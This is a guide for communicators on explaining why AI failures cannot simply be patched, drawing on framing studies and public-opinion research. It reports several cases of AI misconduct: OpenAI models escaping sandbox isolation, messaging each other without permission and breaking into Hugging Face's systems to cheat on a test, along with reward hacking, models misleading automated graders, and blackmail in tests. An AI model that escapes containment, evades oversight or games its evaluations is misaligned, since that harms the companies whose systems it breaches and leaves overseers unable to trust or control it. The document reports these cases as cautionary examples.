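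The FrameWorks Institute also has a different purpose, which is to turn people's attention from an AI takeover to present injustices. In focus groups and interviews, people who had worried about AI taking over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and began to describe it as something humans can control. The institute counts this as a success, but someone explaining why AI failures cannot simply be patched should be wary of it. A model doesn't need consciousness to break into a company's computers during a test, and telling people that humans can control AI may strengthen their belief that humans can also fix it. The institute also warns that calling AI unconscious could make it seem objective and free of error.

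### Five comparisons and the repairs they suggest

Other comparisons describe more directly how developers make a model. A communicator can say that AI is grown and not built, explain that a chatbot predicts text, or compare training to raising a child, training an animal or baking a cake. The institute included none of these in its 32 survey messages, so for now communicators have to judge them by how well they match what developers do.

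Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "grown, not crafted" conveys that nobody wrote an AI model's behaviour. A gardener who dislikes the shape of a tree can prune it, feed it differently or plant another, but has no line of code to correct when a branch bends left. But because trees also grow by themselves, people may wrongly conclude that a model keeps changing after its release, or that its faults are acts of nature for which no company is responsible.

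People can sometimes find something useful inside a model, although "grown" also suggests that they never can. Lin describes the case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It was trained to avoid politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Some outside groups reduced this avoidance by training the model on uncensored answers. Others removed the weights most closely associated with the censorship, and reported that the model then answered the questions and largely kept its scores on standard tests. Removing weights in this way is unusually close to a patch, but people still had to test the model to judge the result.

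Comparing training to bringing up a child helps explain why a lesson may not carry over to new situations. Parents can teach a child not to hit a brother and then hear from the school that the child has hit a classmate. Giving reasons may work better than a list of forbidden acts, and Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude on answers that explained its values. But the comparison can mislead, because a child can learn from a single scolding and remember it next week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot this way may correct it in conversation, accept its apology and wrongly expect the next customer to benefit. Children also tend to grow out of bad habits. Each child is one person, whereas all copies of a model have the same weights and so the same fault.

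Dog training is a better comparison for explaining what rewards do. Suppose an owner gives a dog treats for staying off the sofa, and it stays off whenever the owner is in the room. The dog may have learned to stay off the sofa, or only to stay off while somebody is watching, and the owner can't tell which without leaving the room. Developers have the same difficulty when a model does well on tests that resemble its training. The comparison also shows how a trainer can reward the wrong thing by accident, as OpenAI apparently did when it rewarded answers that users liked and its model learned to flatter them. But a dog wants food and company, keeps learning from its owner every day and can't write computer code, so the comparison may make a model seem more alive and less capable than it is. It may also reassure people too much, since many would trust a well-trained dog completely.

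Of the five comparisons, the cake shows most clearly why engineers can't just remove the fault. If a baker uses salt instead of sugar, nobody can pick out the salt afterwards, because it is in every slice. The comparison is wrong in suggesting that the only remedy is to start again, since developers routinely change a finished model by training it further. It also makes the diagnosis look too easy, because the baker can tell from one bite what to change, and the next cake will be fine. Comparing a filter to icing is fair, but people may then think of post-training as icing too, when it changes the model itself.

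The description of a chatbot as predicting text is literally true of each step. It explains how a model can invent a court case, because a plausible citation is a likely continuation whether or not the case exists. It also gives people who picture a database a reason to doubt that there is a stored answer to edit. But by itself it explains little about repair, and Lin warns that it can make the technology sound trivial.

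Lin also points out that several slogans about AI began as analogies with a limited purpose. "A blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", for example, was a point about compression. Such phrases mislead when people treat them as a complete account. A communicator can reduce this risk by using each comparison for one point and then dropping it. The cake can be used to explain why nobody can cut the fault out, and the dog to explain why a passed test isn't proof. For the basic contrast with software, "trained, not written line by line" is accurate and needs no comparison.

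### Human-like words and mechanical explanations

One objection to comparing AI with children and dogs is that describing software in human terms leads people to believe it has a mind and to trust it too much. Critics also make this objection to words such as "learns" and "thinks". The FrameWorks toolkit therefore advises against metaphors that imply AI thinks, decides or knows things by itself.

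Experiments on wording give this worry little support so far. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) surveyed 954 people about fictitious AI products, describing the products in human-like terms to some and not to others. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust a product. The combination of product type and type of human-like wording seemed to matter more.

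Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a wider range of opinions. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, into two versions each. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The analysis included 718 people who had read one of these versions and passed a comprehension test. The 13 measures covered matters such as responsibility for harm and the loss of human control. The evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. The study tested only a single reading, so it doesn't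 rule out an effect from years of exposure.

Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a text's subject seems to matter more than whether it uses verbs that normally describe people. The drop in confidence matters here because someone who doubts safety tests has a reason to doubt an announcement that a fault has been fixed. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so part of the drop could have come from the change in questions.

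Presenting AI as a companion goes further than using a human verb, and it does affect what people believe. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among people who watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The mechanical explanation did not lower the ratings compared with no video.

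Some other effects of the machine video could work against a warning about repair. People who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Learning how a model works may make it seem easier to manage. A communicator who wants to explain the limits of what developers can correct has to state them, because listeners may not work them out from the mechanism.

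In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues studied behaviour by asking 604 people to answer eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. One, for example, confirmed that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had watched. When a response contradicted itself, however, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They accepted consistent responses about as readily as everyone else. A mechanical explanation can apparently make people slightly more alert to a visible sign of error. A fluent, consistent falsehood has no such sign, and participants in general were no less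 likely to accept Theta's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

None of these researchers asked whether developers could remove a fault. But their results suggest that saying a model "learned" something does little immediate harm, as long as the message as a whole doesn't present the model as a companion.

### Letting people train a model themselves

People can also see for themselves that training produces a model's behaviour. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) introduces the Little Language Machine, a tool that trains a tiny language model in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. The user picks some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and starts the training. The model produces random characters at first, but within minutes it writes fairly coherent text, although nobody has written any rules for it to follow.

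Pope and Tedre used the tool in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. Students first explained in writing why language models sometimes produce false or nonsensical text. For homework, they trained models on different texts, watched how the output changed and wrote about what they saw. Then they answered the same questions again, which gave the researchers 162 pairs of answers.

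After one week's homework, mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. The misconceptions included the ideas that a model searches the web and fails to find the answer, and that it mistranslates English results into Finnish. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. These are large changes for such a short time, and they replace the idea that a lookup failed with the idea that the fault comes from how the model was made.

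The study had no control group, so some students might have improved just from thinking about the question twice. They had also spent the week using a tool that displays dataset size and training progress, and may have repeated its vocabulary without understanding much more. As computing students, they were probably easier to teach than the general public. The researchers didn't ask how to correct a model, and some of what the students learned could mislead them about that. Many wrote that the dataset was too small or the training too short. That is a good explanation for the faults of a tiny model trained for a few minutes on a laptop, but it suggests that a company could fix a large model's faults with more data and longer training.

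A teacher could adapt the exercise to cover repair. After training a model on children's stories, the class could try to stop it from mentioning wolves. Students could train it further on stories without wolves, then check whether wolves still turn up after an unusual prompt and whether the other animals have changed. They could also write a few lines of code to delete the word "wolf" from the output, and see that the model still produces stories about a grey animal with big teeth. Pope and Tedre didn't try this, and wolves might be easier to remove from such a small model than from a large one. But students would be attempting a correction themselves, which the original homework didn't require.

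### A worked explanation for a manager

The following explanation is for the manager who has to decide whether a chatbot may issue refunds without supervision:

> Our customer assistant runs on an AI model that learned from huge amounts of text. Nobody wrote its answers, or rules for producing them. When it tells a customer something wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code or database entry for an engineer to correct. The supplier can change its instructions, block certain answers or train it further, and this often makes a mistake much rarer. But the supplier can't promise that the mistake has gone, because a customer may ask in a way that nobody tested. Further training can also change answers that used to be fine. So if the supplier says it has fixed a problem, we should ask how the assistant does on questions unlike the ones used for the fix. Whatever the reply, staff should approve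 every refund, and the assistant should not be able to issue one itself.

This wording leaves out weights, probabilities and consciousness because none of them would change what the manager does. It also has no comparison, though the dog on the sofa is useful if the manager asks why a good test result isn't enough. Nobody has tested the wording, so anyone who wants to use it should first ask a few managers to read it and say what they are thinking.

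The opening sentence, about learning from text, is for people who think somebody typed in the answers. It also follows the advice to begin with how the thing works, not with the mistaken belief. "Nobody wrote its answers, or rules for producing them" corrects the beliefs that the assistant follows a script and that programmers taught it to write by giving it rules.

The sentence about code and databases addresses both the belief that AI failures can be patched and the more common belief that the AI stores answers someone can edit. It needs the word "usually", because the app around the model can have ordinary bugs and some assistants look things up in documents that staff can correct.

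Listing what the supplier can do prevents the opposite mistake of thinking that nobody can improve an AI model. The next sentence, on what the supplier can't promise, corrects the belief that a fixed fault stays fixed. It gives a reason the manager can picture, which is that the fault may return when a customer asks for something in an odd way.

The explanation includes "Training can also change answers that used to be fine" because people expect a repair to affect only the broken part. The question for the supplier corrects the assumption that a good score on the original problem is enough to show that the repair worked, and the manager can ask it without technical knowledge.

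The final sentence corrects the idea that it is safe to give the assistant full powers now and deal with mistakes as they come up. The protection it describes comes from a member of staff and from ordinary code, which programmers can check and, if necessary, patch.

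## Choosing examples and risks to talk about

A manager who has to decide about refunds already has a reason to listen. Most people don't, so communicators usually tie the explanation to something that might worry them, such as losing a job, harm to a child, a recent incident or human extinction. Researchers have tested which of these subjects people find compelling, but not which one best helps people understand why AI failures cannot simply be patched, and the most compelling one may be a poor illustration.

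### Eighteen messages on six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper openly argues for mobilising the public over the risks of AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 US adults online. They had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity).

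They used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. On an ordinary rating scale, people can call everything very important, but here they had to choose. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

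Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each message appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A message that people picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

Every question adds one pick of each kind, so the scores balance out around zero. Some of the 18 messages will score above zero and others below, whether all of them would move people to contact their representative or none would. The scores therefore show which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them is strong.

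Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The researchers conclude that a message's theme matters more than its wording. But they tested only three messages on each theme, so one low-scoring message can change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme would have averaged zero, but a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered its score. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so that result probably depends least on wording.

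The survey also measured only what people said would move them to act, not whether anyone signed a petition or understood AI any better afterwards. The foundation's own focus groups give some reason to doubt the top result. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected threats to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why extinction came last

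Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they tend to dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes accounts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Psychologists have found these effects in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them in messages about AI.

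People may also just find extinction unlikely, as several polls cited in the paper suggest. That is a sensible view for someone who assumes that engineers would fix a dangerous AI. The belief that AI can be patched could therefore be part of why warnings about extinction do badly, though the survey didn't ask about this. If it is, the explanation of why AI can't simply be patched should come before the warning.

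*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an apparent exception because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can take an enormous danger seriously when they know of a smaller event like it.

### Which subjects illustrate the point

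Job losses came first in the survey, but they are a poor example of a failure that nobody can patch. A company usually replaces its translators because the AI translates well enough, not because the AI is faulty. The explanation does matter if the company also dismisses the people who used to catch mistakes, because the AI's developer can't restore that protection with an update.

Harm to children is a good example to use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. The developer can make such answers rarer but can't promise that no other teenager will get one. People also pay attention to these cases. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a 16-year-old and the lawsuit that followed.

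Such stories need care because a suicide rarely has a single cause, and because a vivid case, though memorable, can make the danger seem more common than it is. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which is partly why the researchers recommend vivid cases. A communicator who tells such a story should also say how often such cases happen, or say that nobody knows.

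Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about familiar harms will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that also protect against catastrophe. They want to start from what people already care about because AI itself is a low priority for most voters. It ranked 30th of 40 issues in March 2026, though it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues admit that public pressure could instead stop at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots. Nobody has tested whether explaining why AI failures cannot simply be patched would help, but it might, since people who understand this have a reason to ask for more than a company's promise that it has fixed its chatbot.

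A false message can also do well in a test. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises Blue Rose Research for testing a political advert which claimed that AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure. The test measured how well the advert moved voters towards Democratic candidates, and a frightening made-up figure may do that better than an accurate one.

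### Warnings from company heads and a real incident

Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, found a way to make catastrophic risk more believable. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see how they reacted to each part of a script. The plan was to begin with present worries, such as jobs and harm to children, then move on to catastrophic risks and finish with proposals for regulation.

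In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Over the next few weeks, details emerged of a break-in by OpenAI's models into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the danger had sounded like conjecture in July but now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

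The incident may have caused the improvement, but the script had also changed in other ways. The August version added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI is making people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the scripts, so the August group may have been easier to persuade, or other news may have affected them. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part.

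The groups also tested persuasion rather than understanding. Someone can be horrified by the incident and still assume that OpenAI's engineers have since patched whatever went wrong. Some goals also may not require persuading people to fear a catastrophe. In July, both participants who feared one and those who didn't supported six proposed measures, such as making AI companies report worrying incidents.

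### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got online, exchanged messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. A main motive was to cheat by finding the answers to their test.

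The models had been leaving each other messages since May, on a shared service inside OpenAI. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. Over the next two days engineers closed the weaknesses they had found, cancelled the models' access and rebuilt the service. These were ordinary software repairs. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the models were online and exchanging messages again. OpenAI says in its longer technical report that they did this through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own models until 20 July.

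The repairs did not change the models, which still had the same tendencies. OpenAI traced these partly to training. During training, the model mainly responsible had tried more and more often to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and some of these attempts had earned a reward. The company thinks that training models to work in teams had also taught them, in rare cases, to communicate without permission.

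The models also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages.

OpenAI's response therefore went beyond closing the second set of flaws. It began to isolate its test systems more thoroughly and to monitor its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also changed its training to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot and says future incidents may not resemble it. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models that same summer, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

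This is a good example for explaining why AI failures cannot simply be patched, because the engineers found and patched specific flaws, much as PHP's developers did. The patches stopped the models from using those flaws but not from looking for others.

The word "patch" can still confuse listeners. OpenAI says in its technical report that it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen in training, though some still occur. Presumably, this means engineers repaired the tasks or scoring programs that had allowed the cheating. A listener could easily think they had removed the model's tendency to cheat.

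### The case for speaking plainly about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may make people defensive. Soares, who co-wrote the book of that name, argues for the opposite approach in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He says that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed to mention extinction and are likely to dismiss the risk, but are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious threat.

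Soares also thinks that a cautious message can arouse suspicion. A California bill called SB 1047, which would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, was vetoed. Soares had advised being much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it had failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had seen it as an attempt to hamper an ordinary industry, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual paperwork. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

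Soares's evidence is mostly advance praise for the book. Of about seven national security professionals the authors approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to unsolicited emails. Soares acknowledges that the evidence is filtered in some ways. People who agree to read a whole book are also very different from people who see one sentence in an online survey.

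*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event at Harvard where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin, a physicist there, and took questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

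The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The results suggest that an hour of plain talk about extinction doesn't drive away newcomers who are interested enough to come. They don't show how it would affect everyone else, or whether anyone learned why a developer can't guarantee a correction.

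Politicians may also respond to plain speaking. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the parliamentarians agreed to support the group's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging that AI could cause extinction. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had more than 110 UK lawmakers in its coalition, according to its *2025 Impact report*. These are the campaign's own counts, and nobody tried a milder message on a similar group of politicians for comparison.

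García Martínez relied heavily on warnings from authorities, which had failed with Engagious's conservatives. Who gave the warnings may partly explain the difference. García Martínez showed the parliamentarians a statement signed by Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists as well as company heads. When some parliamentarians still suspected the company heads of hyping their product, García Martínez pointed to the scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. Engagious mentions only the three businessmen. The parliamentarians also had a 45-minute briefing in which they could ask basic questions. García Martínez advises explaining how AI systems work before raising ideas such as an AI that schemes.

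A single sentence about extinction may therefore do badly with the general public while a long conversation persuades some of the people who agree to have one. Nobody has compared the two directly. Using extinction to explain why AI failures cannot simply be patched also requires listeners to accept a prediction that no incident so far can confirm. A communicator who believes the prediction can use a real incident to explain what developers can't guarantee, and then separately describe their own fears about future AI. Hiding those fears would be a mistake, because listeners who found out later could reasonably feel misled.

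### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of warnings about human extinction from AI worry that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

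The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause such harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the researchers found no such effect in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

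This is reasonably good evidence that a communicator can mention extinction without making an audience forget about bias or misinformation. But people could give both kinds of risk high ratings, whereas a government with limited money or a newspaper with limited space has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

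The argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions also has gaps. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this version. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

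### A checklist for an honest example

A communicator who wants to use an incident should first be able to answer four questions about it.

1. What failed? The fault may lie in the model's behaviour, in ordinary code or in people's decisions, and in the Hugging Face case it lay in all three. The description should also be exact. Engagious's outline says that the model engaged in deception. OpenAI did find that models had tried to mislead the automated programs marking their work, but it found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers.

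2. What did people repair? An account that leaves out the repairs of early July makes the engineers look helpless, and a listener who later hears about them may stop trusting the rest of the story.

3. What did the repair leave in place? If the answer is nothing, the example is an ordinary bug and shows that patching works. In the Hugging Face case, the models' tendency to cheat remained. It's harder to say how well the later measures work. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this wasn't a held-out test.

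4. What does the case not prove? It doesn't show that the public version of ChatGPT would break into a company. The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. Nor does the case show that the incident was unavoidable. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, the company missed several chances to stop it. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and in June staff who were investigating an alert decided not to halt the test.

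It also helps to know that most of the details here come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. Outside scrutiny was useful but short: for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company examining the models' conduct. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed everything.

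A communicator could tell the story to a general audience like this:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some AI models that were supposed to stay off the internet, but they got online. Engineers closed the security holes, but within days the models got out another way and broke into another company's computers to look for the answers to their test. Closing the holes was right, but it didn't change what the models were inclined to do. For that, OpenAI had to change how it trains them, and it can't be sure the change will work every time. This doesn't mean the chatbot on your phone will do the same. The models were running without the usual protections, the one mainly responsible was never meant for the public, and staff had missed earlier warnings.

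The last sentence makes the story less frightening and may reduce the effect that Engagious saw, but it answers the objections a well-informed listener is most likely to raise. Someone with only a few seconds could leave out the missed warnings but should still say that the models were running without the usual protections. Otherwise, people will probably assume that the chatbot they use would behave the same way.

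## Holding the conversation and answering common replies

Anyone who writes a script for a general audience has to guess what the audience believes, but in a conversation they can ask. Boyd Kane's essay *Experts have it easy*, which is mainly about people learning skilled work, helps explain why a specialist who doesn't ask may guess wrong. Novices often don't notice that there is a decision to make, so telling them to check their work for mistakes is useless. Once an expert points out the decision, they can often choose well, or at least see why the expert's choice is right.

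Someone who assumes that engineers will patch an AI is in a similar position, and won't mention the assumption unless asked. Experts have a different problem. Kane, who argues from experience and offers no data, thinks they rely on intuitions they can't easily put into words, and that a novice watching them can't tell their few important decisions from matters of taste. An AI expert may therefore talk at length about tokens and reward models and leave out the one fact that would have changed the listener's mind.

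In a comment under the essay, Kane adds that "expert" is a relative term. Someone can be an expert on AI safety compared with their grandmother and a novice compared with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A software engineer who explains AI to their family may know a lot about patches and very little about how developers train a model.

### An order for the conversation

If a friend tells you that their bank's chatbot invented an overdraft fee, it helps to start by asking how they think it came up with the fee. An open question, such as "What do you think happens between your question and its answer?", is better than a list of options, because people tend to choose whatever sounds familiar. Before correcting anything, you can listen for where your friend thinks the fault is, which might be in a stored answer, in the code, or with a person typing the replies in an office.

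You can then ask your friend what they expect to happen once the bank hears about the mistake, and what the chatbot would tell them if they asked again next month. The first question isn't enough because two people who both imagine a database may expect different repairs. If your friend says the bank won't bother to fix it, they distrust the bank, and an explanation of training won't change that.

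These questions don't conflict with the FrameWorks researchers' advice not to open with the false belief, because your friend is describing their own picture in their own words and you aren't repeating a myth to them. Describing that picture aloud could still make them more attached to it, so it's better not to ask them to defend it.

The one difference worth explaining now is that nobody wrote the chatbot's answers, so its developers correct it by training it, which can make a mistake rarer but usually can't guarantee that it's gone. It helps to start from what your friend said. If they imagined a database, they first need to hear that there is usually no stored answer to edit, and if they imagined faulty code, that the code is probably working as intended. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, quotes a warning from Yudkowsky that people who explain something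 badly have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. For example, someone who has never heard that a model is trained won't get much from an explanation of the limits of retraining.

Finally, you can ask your friend to predict a new case. The bank announces that it has fixed the chatbot, and a customer asks about the same fee in the middle of a long complaint about something else. Would your friend rely on the answer? "It's probably right, but I'd check" is a good reply. A friend who is sure that the false fee can't come back still thinks of the fix as a software patch, while one who is sure it will has taken the lesson too far and may now believe that nobody can improve a chatbot. It also helps to ask about an ordinary bug, such as the bank's app showing every payment twice. Your friend should expect an engineer to find and remove that fault.

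Nobody has tested this order, but it gives the friend plenty of time to talk, which Kane would approve of. Kane thinks experts undervalue "just talking" with novices and prefer to answer specific questions because that feels more useful. Given time, novices could often find those answers themselves. They can't easily find somebody else who will listen to them describe what they are doing and notice the error they didn't know to ask about.

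Tone matters too. Kane warns that one snide comment from an expert can crush a novice's confidence, and considers a sour expert worse than no expert at all. Telling people that it is sensible to expect a patch does no harm.

### Seven common replies

People often object to the explanation. Each of the seven objections below rests on a partly correct assumption, so the suggested answers begin by agreeing with something. The answers are short because a long one turns the conversation back into a lecture.

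A common reply is "Just turn it off." That works only if somebody notices the problem in time and can shut the system down. Often somebody does, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to connect the break-in to its own models. And nobody can switch off copies of a model that strangers have downloaded.

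> You can turn off a model that runs on your own computers, and it's worth planning for that. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and turning the model off doesn't undo what it has already done. The fault will also still be there when you turn it back on.

People who suggest adding a rule usually think a model carries out its instructions the way a program does. Adding a rule is a good idea if a programmer puts it in the ordinary code around the model, where it can block an action.

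> It depends on where you put the rule. If ordinary code blocks every payment over £50, the model can't make one, whatever it writes. If you only tell the model not to make such payments, it will usually comply, but nothing forces it to.

When people suggest filtering out the bad answers, the difficulty is that a filter can only remove the ones it detects, though filters do catch many. To help separate the filter's effects from the model's, Lin suggests asking what changes when developers add or remove the model's later training but keep the filters the same. Someone who asks this already understands that the model has its own tendencies, which the filter may be hiding.

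> A good filter is worth having, but it will still miss some bad answers and block some good ones, because it can't always tell them apart. It also doesn't change the model behind it, so anyone who gets round the filter gets the original behaviour.

People expect the next version to be better because they have spent years buying better phones. Some evidence from AI supports this, since newer Claude models stopped blackmailing people in tests. But a newer model can also do worse, as Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's simulated break-in.

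> It may well be better at this. New versions can also be worse at something the old one did properly, so I'd want to see how it does on tests nobody trained it for. What would you like to do until it arrives?

Many people assume that whoever makes a thing must understand it, so they find it hard to believe that engineers don't know how their own product works. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. An American campaigner quoted in the same account met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model. Engineers do understand the training program, and they sometimes trace a habit to its cause, as OpenAI did with its goblins. García Martínez also likes to quote Anthropic's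 chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in a podcast that "maybe" people understood 3% of how AI systems work. That was an impression from 2025 or earlier, so it's better not to present it as a measurement.

> They know how they trained it, and they can see every number inside it, but they usually can't tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. So they have to test it to find out what it does.

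Some people, often programmers, reply that all software has bugs. That is true, and so is the point they may be making, that people manage well with imperfect tools. But they are assuming, without saying so, that an AI model has the same kind of faults as other software, only more of them.

> Yes, and some bugs go unnoticed for decades. But once somebody finds one in ordinary code, they can usually change the faulty lines and check the change. With a model, they can make the fault rarer but can't be sure it's gone, so we need protections that work even if it comes back.

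The last of these objections, that AI only predicts words, may mean either that AI can't do anything serious or that it must be easy to fix. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Lin asks people who hold this view how the model's behaviour changes when developers connect it to tools.

> It does predict words, but if a program treats those words as commands, they can delete a file or send an email. And nobody wrote the predictions by hand, so you can't just look up the wrong one and correct it.

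### Objections that are not about the technology

Some people accept the whole explanation of training and still aren't worried. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez recommends responding to a vague "that won't happen" with questions until the person states the belief behind it. In this case the follow-up question was whether boards always work perfectly to prevent harm. García Martínez says most people quickly see that they don't.

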